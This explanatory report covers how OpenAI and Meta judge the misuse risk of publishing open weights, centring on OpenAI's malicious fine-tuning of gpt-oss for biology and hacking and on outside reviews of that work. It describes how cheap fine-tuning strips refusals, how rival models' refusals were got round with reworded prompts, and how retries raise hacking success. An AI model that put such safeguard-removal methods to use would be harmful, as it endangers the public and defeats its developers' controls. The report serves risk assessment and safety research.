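# What OpenAI and Meta concluded about the misuse risk of releasing model weights

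## What must a developer judge before it publishes a model's weights?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify without the developer's involvement. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Many AI companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface (API). Others publish them, as Meta did for years with its Llama models. In August 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Both companies have publicly explained how they judge whether a model's weights are too dangerous to publish. OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to be as harmful as possible and reported the results. Meta wrote a policy, the Frontier AI Framework, on when it would withhold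 weights.

People often call models with published weights "open source", but this is usually inaccurate because developers tend to keep the training data and code private. Even so, the weights alone let a university or a small firm build on a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They can adapt the model to a minority language, or run it on their own machines to keep sensitive data in-house. The same report finds that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. The developer therefore has to determine whether its model is still that weak before publishing the weights, because publication removes most ways of correcting a mistake.

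### What the developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, that turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the company could not do the same with gpt-oss, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they have. The larger of the two gpt-oss models had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. A hosting site can take a model down, which probably deters casual misusers, but anyone determined will find another copy.

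The developer also loses the protections that sit outside the model. A company that runs a closed model can filter requests and answers, watch for patterns of abuse, check who its customers are and close their accounts. These protections run on the company's servers, so they don't apply when someone downloads the weights and runs them at home. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, described the result as a loss of control and visibility, meaning that the developer can't stop misuse and usually won't know about it. Some developers publish a filter alongside the weights, which helps honest users avoid accidents, but users can easily switch it off.

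The remaining safeguards are those the developer trained into the weights, mainly the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data or tasks, can remove this tendency. An attacker briefly trains the model on examples of harmful requests with full answers, and the refusals fade while most of the model's knowledge stays. Even early experiments needed few resources. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several, including one in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another in which Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples.

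Those are old models, and researchers have since worked hard on making weights resist tampering, with modest results so far. Casper and colleagues report that the best methods withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when attacked by someone other than their inventors. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Saad Hossain, who led a 2026 study of tampering described in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, doubts that today's defences can guarantee a published model's safety once others start to modify it.

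Two facts temper this a little. First, the protections on closed models can also be bypassed. People get around them with cleverly worded prompts, and researchers have removed one closed model's protections through the fine-tuning service its developer sold. Second, the largest open models take expensive hardware and skill to run and retrain, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect well-resourced attackers to account for most of the danger at the frontier. But they also note that only one such group needs to strip a model's protections, because it can then upload the model for people who don't have the skill to retrain it themselves.

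### Why refusal tests fall short

Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe prompts, as Google did for Gemma and Meta did for Llama 3 in 2024. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that refusal rates are somewhat informative, but say their key flaw is that they describe only the version the developer released.

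A model's refusal rate doesn't show how dangerous a modified copy could be, because it measures how often the model declines requests rather than what the model can do. A model that refuses every request about pathogens may contain a great deal of information about them or none. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of questions about making biological threats because it declined to answer them. The problem is probably worse for larger models, since Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with size.

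To learn what a modified copy of its model could do, a developer has to make one. Wallace and colleagues distinguish two ways an attacker might modify a model. Anti-refusal training makes the model comply with requests it was trained to refuse. Domain-specific training goes further and tries to make the model better at the dangerous subject, for example by training it on laboratory problems or hacking exercises. OpenAI calls the whole approach malicious fine-tuning (MFT), and it has since gained wider backing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats an analysis of harms under MFT as required for any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model.

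Such a test depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most the model can do. A developer learns very little when a half-hearted attack fails. Attackers can also go beyond fine-tuning by merging two models, removing parts of one, or giving it a textbook to draw on when they use it. Supplying text in this way can get around one of the more promising defences, which is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues cite a model that had no knowledge of biological threats but still answered questions about them well once it was given the relevant text.

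How hard the testers should try depends on which attackers they expect. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, criticises developers for routinely leaving this vague and argues that they should write down in advance the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Testers who imitate a lone amateur with a month to spare can reach the opposite conclusion about the same weights from testers who imitate a funded team.

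### Absolute and marginal risk

Once a developer has a worst-case score for its model, it needs something to compare the score with. It can assess absolute risk, which is the danger the model poses measured against a fixed threshold, or marginal risk, which is the danger its release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

On an invented scale of dangerous capability, the threshold is 50, the best available open-weight model scores 39, and a developer wants to publish one that scores 40. The new model passes the absolute test because it is ten points below the threshold, and it passes the marginal test because it is only one point above what anyone can already download. If the best available model scored 51 and the new one 52, the release would still pass the marginal test because it would still add only one point, but it would fail the absolute test because 52 is above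 the threshold.

| | Best existing open model | New model | Marginal test | Absolute test (threshold 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 39 | 40 | Pass | Pass |
| Second case | 51 | 52 | Pass | Fail |

There is a decent argument for publishing in the second case. Withholding a model that scores 52 achieves little when one that scores 51 is already on thousands of hard drives, and Tse and colleagues agree that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is cheap and available elsewhere. The counterargument is that a series of releases can cross the threshold without anyone deciding to cross it. Twelve releases, each one point better than the last, would take the best open model from 39 to 51, and each would pass the marginal test. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described this danger. Wallace and colleagues also concede it, although they gave marginal comparisons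 more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases. They want developers to consider absolute risk too, so that small steps do not add up to a dangerous level.

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If that lag holds, a dangerous capability that first appears in a closed model could become part of the open-weight baseline within the same year.

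Marginal risk is also harder to measure than the example suggests, because the result can depend on which baseline the developer chooses. A release may appear to add a lot of risk compared with other open-weight models but none compared with closed models. But the company behind a closed model monitors its use and can shut it off, so an open model with the same score adds some risk that the scores don't show. Zhang adds that marginal comparisons mean little without shared baselines, which are difficult to establish.

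A weakness of the absolute test is that someone has to choose the threshold. Several groups think it should be lower for open weights than for closed ones, because a closed model that reaches the threshold can still have working filters around it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests setting it well below the level of human experts, for instance at half that level. Tse and colleagues also argue for lower thresholds, and would adjust them as society's defences change. A capability that is intolerable today might be tolerable once companies that make DNA to order check every order for dangerous sequences.

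OpenAI's fixed threshold is the High capability level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards they need. A model reaches High when its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", meaning that they make known routes to severe harm considerably easier. In biology, the model must give novices meaningful help that enables them to create known biological threats. The definition doesn't cover help to experts or the invention of new pathogens. The help must also provide uplift, an improvement over what novices could manage with the other means available, so this nominally absolute test includes a comparison with existing tools. The definition doesn't quantify "meaningful". OpenAI infers the level from test scores, most of them on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work, together with a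 broader judgement about threats and safeguards.

### Companies as their own judges

The Preparedness Framework and Meta's Frontier AI Framework are two of many company safety frameworks. Such a framework is a set of if-then commitments. If a model's tested capabilities cross a stated threshold, the company will take stated precautions, which range from restricting access to verified users to not releasing the model. Meta's framework sorts models into moderate, high and critical risk. Governments and companies formally introduced the idea of these frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Two years later, Zhang finds that their effectiveness remains largely untested and that it is unclear whether companies would keep to them under pressure.

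In each case, the company that wants to publish the model also sets the risk threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and interprets the results. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require developers to disclose how they manage risk, but largely leave the technical details to them. The US government's voluntary safety review for AI models apparently excludes open-weight models, and MacCarthy (2026) objects to this in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out that when companies judge their own models, one can consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes its equivalent after hardly any testing. They also observe that Meta released its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own framework, though the framework had never promised one.

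In a 2026 survey, Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the most popular 2025 model family from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face as of October 2025. Six mentioned filtering harmful material from the training data. Only OpenAI, with gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the weights. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. The survey covers only what developers wrote down, so some may have run tests they never described.

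In May 2026, the research organisation RAND published a wider survey, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). It proposed four approaches to evaluating open-weight models and checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. Stephen Casper worked on both surveys, so they are not fully independent, but the second is large enough that a few unusual choices of model could hardly explain the result.

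In November 2026, Tse and colleagues found that the field still had no risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Their framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. The Casper survey had found nothing in any category for Z.AI's GLM-4.5. Z.AI says that for GLM-5.3, released in 2026, it let vetted security partners test the model first, then opened access more broadly, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

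## What did OpenAI find when it trained gpt-oss to do harm?

OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as capable as it could in biology and cybersecurity, but the model did not reach High capability in either. OpenAI also found that releasing the model would not significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. It released the model on 5 August 2025 along with a study of this work by Wallace and colleagues and the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes the models and their safety tests. The numbers in the two documents are not exactly comparable, because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of the model, while OpenAI used the release version for the card. OpenAI did all the malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b, the larger and more capable of the two models.

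### The attacker and the training

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, knows machine learning, and can collect specialised data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. This attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of extra training on a finished one. Tse and colleagues expect roughly this well-resourced group to cause most of the danger at the frontier.

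To simulate an attacker, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to do harm, mostly through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model attempts many tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and gradually shifts towards the kind of attempt that scores well. OpenAI used the same software that it uses to train its own reasoning models, so few real attackers could match the technique. It described its methods only in outline and did not release the harmful versions of the model.

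OpenAI began with anti-refusal training, which rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%. With a little tuning of the settings, the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. OpenAI then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity.

The Preparedness Framework also tracks a third danger, AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in this category if it is as useful to every OpenAI researcher as a very good mid-career engineer would be. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement because it was not close to that level. They also thought a little more training was unlikely to help much, since the model had already been trained on many software and research tasks before release. OpenAI still ran its self-improvement tests on the released model and the anti-refusal version,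 and found both clearly short of High.

### Biology

For the biology version, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because its earlier work had found that browsing led to much higher scores on these tests. It added public and internal collections of biology and chemistry questions. It also made a new set of laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes for the model to find, because early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at this task. Assembling all this probably takes more expertise than a novice has, so the result is a rough upper limit on what a novice could get from the model.

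Wallace and colleagues then gave the model four main tests. The first is a set of long-form questions, written with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to the release. The second is a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, which people learn by working in a field and rarely write down. The third, ProtocolQA, has 108 questions about published laboratory procedures with a mistake inserted. The model reads what went wrong in the experiment and must say how to fix the procedure. TroubleshootingBench is similar, but its 52 procedures come from scientists' own laboratory work and do not appear online, so a model can't have memorised them.

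The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts, o3 (a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High) and three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | About 20% | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
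| Tacit knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 54%; median expert 42% | Below both | Below | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below | Below | Significantly above all three |

The fine-tuned model had extensive biological knowledge but was worse than experts at working out why an experiment had failed, even after the extra training aimed at that weakness. The judgement that it stayed below High in biology therefore rests heavily on the two debugging tests. OpenAI reports in the card that the model did not meet the company's indicative thresholds on complex debugging, and adds that a text-only model is of limited use for laboratory work that depends on sight.

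The two documents differ on two details, neither of which changes the conclusion. Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model one point above o3 on tacit knowledge, whereas OpenAI names o3 as the best performer on that test in the card. Wallace and colleagues also describe the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while OpenAI describes it in the card as a consensus of experts.

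According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement came from the anti-refusal training and the browsing tool, and less from the specialised biology data. If that is right, an attacker with far less than a seven-figure budget could get much of the same benefit, because removing refusals is cheap and the released gpt-oss can already browse. OpenAI also tried using more computing power per answer by having several copies of the model answer a multiple-choice question independently and taking the most popular answer, but this did not improve scores.

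OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks. The tests cover knowledge of dangerous pathogens, basic molecular biology methods, problems in virology experiments, and expertise that only a few specialists have. Averaged over the four, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio's wider assessment also included long design tasks and manual attempts to draw out dangerous help. OpenAI reports in the card that, across the whole assessment, the fine-tuned model remained below o3 in reliability and depth.

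SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen 3 Thinking because their developers published them after its analysis was complete. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's assessment. OpenAI then added both newer models to its own tests, and it cites their progress as the reason gpt-oss does not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had made the comparison a few months earlier, gpt-oss might have looked like a larger advance.

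#### An uneven comparison

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but ran the rival models as published, using specially worded prompts to get around their refusals. In the main biology tests, the rivals also had no web browser, while the fine-tuned gpt-oss did. To estimate how much browsing might help an open model, Wallace and colleagues tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool apparently built on DeepSeek R1.

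The comparison therefore underestimates how dangerous the rivals could be made, and so tends to exaggerate the risk gpt-oss adds. If a rival scores 40 without the fine-tuning and gpt-oss scores 44 with it, some or all of the four-point gap might disappear once the rival was fine-tuned the same way. This makes the finding of low marginal risk more credible, at least if the rivals would gain from the fine-tuning as gpt-oss did. But the study did not measure how far the existing open models would be from High after comparable fine-tuning.

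Comparing the released gpt-oss with its open rivals is fairer when none of them can browse. Under that condition, at least one rival scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI makes a stronger claim in the introduction to the model card, saying that on most tests an existing open model comes near even the fine-tuned gpt-oss. TroubleshootingBench is a clear exception, since both the original and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did significantly better on it than the open rivals.

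#### Did filtering the training data help?

Before these experiments, OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data it drew from several biology collections. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models had similar biology scores, so the halving seems to have had little effect.

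Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may therefore gain little, at least quickly, by training gpt-oss on more biology text. This seems a bit too hopeful, because the comparison tests the reduced amount of ordinary biology data, and we learn little from it about the hazardous documents that OpenAI filtered out. The researchers concede elsewhere that restoring those documents might improve the model further.

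### Cybersecurity

OpenAI expects most catastrophic harm in cybersecurity to come from skilled attackers who use AI to automate their work and operate on a larger scale. It therefore focused its tests more on whether the model could carry out attacks by itself than on whether it could give advice.

Most of the training used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI trained the model on 264 challenges that were at high-school level, college level or no fixed level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The model could run commands on a computer and search the web, but OpenAI blocked sites that contained solutions and saw no cheating.

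The training helped very little. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Wallace and colleagues stress that every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3's level. In the card, OpenAI calls the results comparable to o3's and puts the gap on professional challenges at three percentage points. The two accounts probably describe the same small difference with different emphasis.

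OpenAI also used five simulated computer networks, in which an attack required several steps. No model completed any of them without help. The documents conflict on whether models succeeded when OpenAI gave them a rough plan of attack. The study implies that models had some success with such hints, but a caption in the card states that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints". OpenAI had no measured human baseline for these tests, but expected a security professional to solve all five networks and most of the challenges.

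Removing refusals and adding browsing, which had helped most in biology, helped little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The trained model didn't try browsing in 74% of attempts, and it found something helpful that way in only 4%. Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or abandoned promising approaches too early, problems that had little to do with hacking itself. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in these general skills, which may be why practice on hacking puzzles added so little.

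Wallace and colleagues also tried training the model on successful solutions from a precursor of o3 and having the model choose the best of several next steps. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

#### How much could an attacker gain by retrying?

A real attacker can let the model try again until it succeeds. To estimate how far this would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a formula to the scores on the professional challenges:

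pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^a))

Here pass@k is the percentage of challenges the model solves at least once in k tries, and p is its chance of success on a single try. If the tries were independent, the chance that all k fail would be (1 − p)^k, which corresponds to a = 1 in the formula. But a model that misunderstands a challenge once will often misunderstand it again. An a below 1 accounts for this by counting k tries as only k^a independent ones.

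In an invented case with p = 0.2, the model solves 75% of challenges when its chance of failing every try falls to 0.25. This requires 0.8^(k^a) = 0.25, so k^a must be about 6.21. If the tries are independent, seven are enough. With a = 0.31, the model solves only about 34% of challenges in seven tries and about 61% in a hundred, and it needs roughly 362 tries to solve 75%.

That is close to Wallace and colleagues' own estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 tries to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They call the estimate naive, and it depends on the fitted curve holding over hundreds of tries. Needing that many tries would hinder an attacker on a live network, who risks detection with each one, more than someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer, where nobody sees the failures.

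### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biological and chemical risk or in cybersecurity, even after robust fine-tuning with the company's own training software. This is a judgement of absolute risk. All the tests that the two documents report for the biological and chemical category are biological.

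Wallace and colleagues accept that releasing gpt-oss may slightly increase the biological capability available from open models, but say it does not significantly advance the frontier. They make no equivalent claim for cybersecurity, where they compared gpt-oss only with o3, not with other open models.

In the original version of their paper, Wallace and colleagues say that the results contributed to the decision on release, though they did not set out to make the final decision themselves. In the 2026 conference version, they say instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm from release "is limited". METR (2025), an AI evaluation organisation and one of the outside reviewers, assessed the fine-tuning method but not the merits of releasing the weights.

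The conclusion also reflects the models that existed in August 2025. OpenAI had started treating one closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology only the month before, and Wallace and colleagues still judged frontier models to be solidly below High in cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July 2026, OpenAI treats all three models in the family, including the cheapest, as High in both areas. In September it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. Being weaker than o3 was decent evidence that gpt-oss was safe to publish, but few developers of new frontier models could now rely on the same comparison. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

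### What the test could have missed

The most serious limitations that Wallace and colleagues acknowledge mean that a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps. For example, it included plenty of cryptography puzzles but no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only basic tools, although other researchers have had better results with systems that keep track of progress and pass parts of a task to other copies of a model. They also did not try adding back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered from the original training data. OpenAI's superior training software may make up for some of these limitations, but it can't supply missing data.

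Some of the scores also have margins of error several points wide, so a one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge or a three-point deficit on hacking challenges is very weak evidence of a real difference. Which model scores higher depends on the test.

Wallace and colleagues measured what gpt-oss adds only by test scores, but acknowledged that other things could matter, such as how easy a model is to run and retrain or how often it makes things up. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single high-end chip, whereas DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger. An attacker might well prefer gpt-oss to a larger model with the same score because it is cheaper to use. However, without browsing, gpt-oss gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and a novice might not notice mistakes in its laboratory instructions.

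### Later open weights

OpenAI did not repeat the test when it released the weights of the gpt-oss-safeguard models in October 2025. These are versions of gpt-oss trained to sort content according to a written policy, for example to help a website moderate posts. OpenAI explains in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that it trained them without additional biology or cybersecurity data, so it considered the earlier worst-case results to apply to them too. This seems reasonable for a modest change to weights that anyone could already download and retrain, but it would be a poor reason to skip the test for a new and more capable model.

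## How did outsiders judge OpenAI's conclusion?

Most of the specialists who commented publicly on gpt-oss, including one who thought the release was a huge mistake, praised how OpenAI tested it. They were less sure that the results ruled out High capability in biology. OpenAI has not published the scores at which it would call a model High, so nobody outside the company can check whether gpt-oss scored below them.

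### The review before release

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws, to comment on its fine-tuning method. The reviewers received an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers. According to METR, the draft covered a trial run on o4-mini, a closed model. OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss afterwards, so the reviewers were mostly advising on the method rather than checking the results.

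OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from reviewers. It acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked urgent, and some of these changes improved the test considerably. METR asked for training data that resembled ProtocolQA more closely, so OpenAI added laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes. OpenAI also created TroubleshootingBench and corrected ProtocolQA, because an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overstated how well models did.

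OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best. OpenAI had already tried this on some tests and expected it to add little. The second was to estimate how much an attacker could gain by using an open model for the questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI thought this would reveal little, because closed models rarely refuse the harmless stand-ins that make up most of its tests. The third was to drop ProtocolQA. METR says OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent requests, so the three it turned down probably came from SecureBio or Kang.

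METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine of those as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. The difference probably comes from METR's request for clear criteria for High, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR lists as only partly addressed.

METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text of METR's review. METR says this did not change its conclusions. However, OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the early draft and the published study, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The reference was about how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear criteria, an issue on which METR remained dissatisfied.

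OpenAI also accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. This limit probably excluded slow experiments, such as watching novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help. METR gave no view on whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, credited the company for fine-tuning the model, seeking outside advice and disclosing which recommendations it had rejected. But he said OpenAI had once promised tests this rigorous for all its frontier models, broken that promise and later quietly withdrawn it. In 2026, ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the study by Wallace and colleagues, though acceptance is a judgement of the research, not of the decision to release the model.

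### What counts as High?

METR had asked, for example, which expert baselines a model must beat to count as High. OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. METR raised the matter again after reading the published study. OpenAI then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

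Pre-registering a threshold means setting it before seeing the result, so that nobody can change it afterwards. This does little to reassure outsiders who can't see the threshold. METR would like developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. As a compromise, it suggests that they share any changes with the public or with outside reviewers before running the tests. OpenAI does call 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench an indicative threshold in the model card, but it doesn't explain whether a model must pass every such threshold or only most of them.

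What the comparison with o3 shows depends heavily on how many biology tests a model must beat experts on to count as High. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four tests, all except ProtocolQA. If a model must beat the experts on all four, ProtocolQA alone kept o3 below High. If three were enough, o3 was already High, and the fact that gpt-oss was generally weaker does little to show that gpt-oss was below High.

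The reviewer who wanted to drop ProtocolQA argued that it is an imperfect test of real troubleshooting. OpenAI replied that the test gave a safety signal the company couldn't get elsewhere, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. Keeping the test seems defensible if troubleshooting is a real obstacle for novices, which is plausible because beginners' experiments often fail.

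TroubleshootingBench also makes OpenAI's conclusion less dependent on ProtocolQA, because o3 and every version of gpt-oss scored below the expert threshold on TroubleshootingBench. But only twelve experts set that test's baseline, so the 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three people.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a post on the model's biology results that there was a 25% chance gpt-oss would in retrospect count as High, and a 35% chance that o3 would. He was fairly happy with the tests and the choice of reviewers, and he accepted that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models at helping with biological harm. But he did not think the results ruled out High. OpenAI had seen more of the evidence than he had, so his guess is a weak reason to think OpenAI was wrong. It does suggest that an informed reader could find the published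 case incomplete.

Greenblatt still tentatively supported the release. He estimated that it would cause about 2,000 bioterrorism deaths in expectation (averaged over possible outcomes), but would save more lives in the long run by helping outside researchers make AI safer. He had made the fuller argument two months earlier in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025). There he estimated that open models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. He thought they would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires an increase of about 0.33 points or some deadlier pandemics.

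He thought the benefits probably outweighed even this harm, because he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected open models to reduce it by helping safety research and raising public awareness. Anyone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely has little reason to agree with him.

### Could an attacker do better?

OpenAI presented its study as a worst-case estimate, but one laboratory's best effort may fall short of the worst case. Greenblatt described the elicitation as low to moderate effort, because OpenAI had not done much research into how to elicit biological ability from a model. OpenAI notes in the card that its hacking scores are probably lower bounds. METR pointed out that a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for its own purposes and then publish the result for others to build on, which OpenAI's threat model does not cover.

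In OpenAI's defence, few attackers have training software as good as its own, so an attacker would probably need new data or much better tools to do much better than OpenAI.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared. This bears out OpenAI's assumption that the refusals would not last. It doesn't show whether anyone has beaten OpenAI's biology or hacking scores, because removing refusals gives a model no new knowledge or skill.

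Özcan and colleagues also complain that OpenAI made its decision without external oversight. This is a little harsh given the outside review, but none of the reviewers had the power to stop the release.

### Do harmless tests predict harm?

Most of OpenAI's tests are harmless stand-ins for steps that Wallace and colleagues consider bottlenecks. A commenter with laboratory experience, replying to Greenblatt, objected that written tests miss manual skills, such as holding a pipette without contaminating the sample or knowing how hard to crush cells, and concluded that nobody really knows how much biological risk these models pose. The tests could overstate the risk if a model that does well on them is useless to a novice with poor manual skills, or understate it if a model that does badly still helps a great deal with planning.

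Wallace and colleagues give a good partial answer when discussing their hacking tests. A high score doesn't prove that a model has reached the High capability level, but a low score is strong evidence that it lacks skills that level requires. The same reasoning applies to biology if novices need help with troubleshooting. A more direct test would be to give novices a laboratory and a model and see how far they get. The commenter believed that OpenAI was arranging such a trial with Los Alamos National Laboratory.

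Others thought the scores exaggerated the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, quotes a commenter called Isopropylpod, who argued that OpenAI had tuned the model to do well on benchmarks. The commenter said that gpt-oss-120b scored below o4-mini, and often below much smaller models, on unusual or private tests, and that it made things up so often that the risk was next to zero. Greenblatt granted that the model might be weaker than it looked, but suspected that rival open models had inflated scores too. David Manheim, who generally opposes releasing frontier model weights, thought gpt-oss was unlikely to be more useful to a bioterrorist than what was already available without monitoring.

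Some users complained about the model's restrictions. Sherveen Mashayekhi couldn't get it to identify a famous song from its lyrics. Another user, phil111, accused OpenAI of stripping out general knowledge to protect ChatGPT from competition. Mowshowitz replied that a model that is easier to attack needs stricter defaults, unless its developer gives up on defending it. The users have a point, though, because the refusals will restrict everyone except determined attackers, who will remove them. Their complaints don't affect the worst-case results, since OpenAI removed the refusals before it ran those tests.

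### Small steps

Mowshowitz approved of OpenAI's rule of testing both absolute and marginal risk on a fine-tuned model, provided that a bad result would have stopped the release. But he worried about repetition, because OpenAI had released a smaller, cheaper and more effective model on the grounds that it was not much better than what already existed, and the next developer could do the same.

Five releases, each 3 points better than the last, would close a 15-point gap to the threshold for High. The margins of error on some of OpenAI's tests are so wide that a 3-point improvement might go unnoticed.

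For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers also apply an absolute test. A developer that does so should stop before the fifth release. However, the test is only as good as its threshold, and OpenAI keeps its threshold private, so outsiders can't see how close a model has come to it.

Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's comparison with other models "a moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Mowshowitz conceded that a small step by OpenAI changes little if such companies will release their models regardless. His stronger objection was that Chinese developers could train their own models on gpt-oss's visible reasoning and catch up faster. For that reason, he thought the release was a huge mistake even apart from the misuse risk.

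### Open models in 2026

By mid-2026, less than a year after OpenAI released gpt-oss, the best open models had probably come close to High capability in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released that June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model did about as well on 70 narrow hacking tasks as two closed models from February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found the model similar to Opus 4.6.

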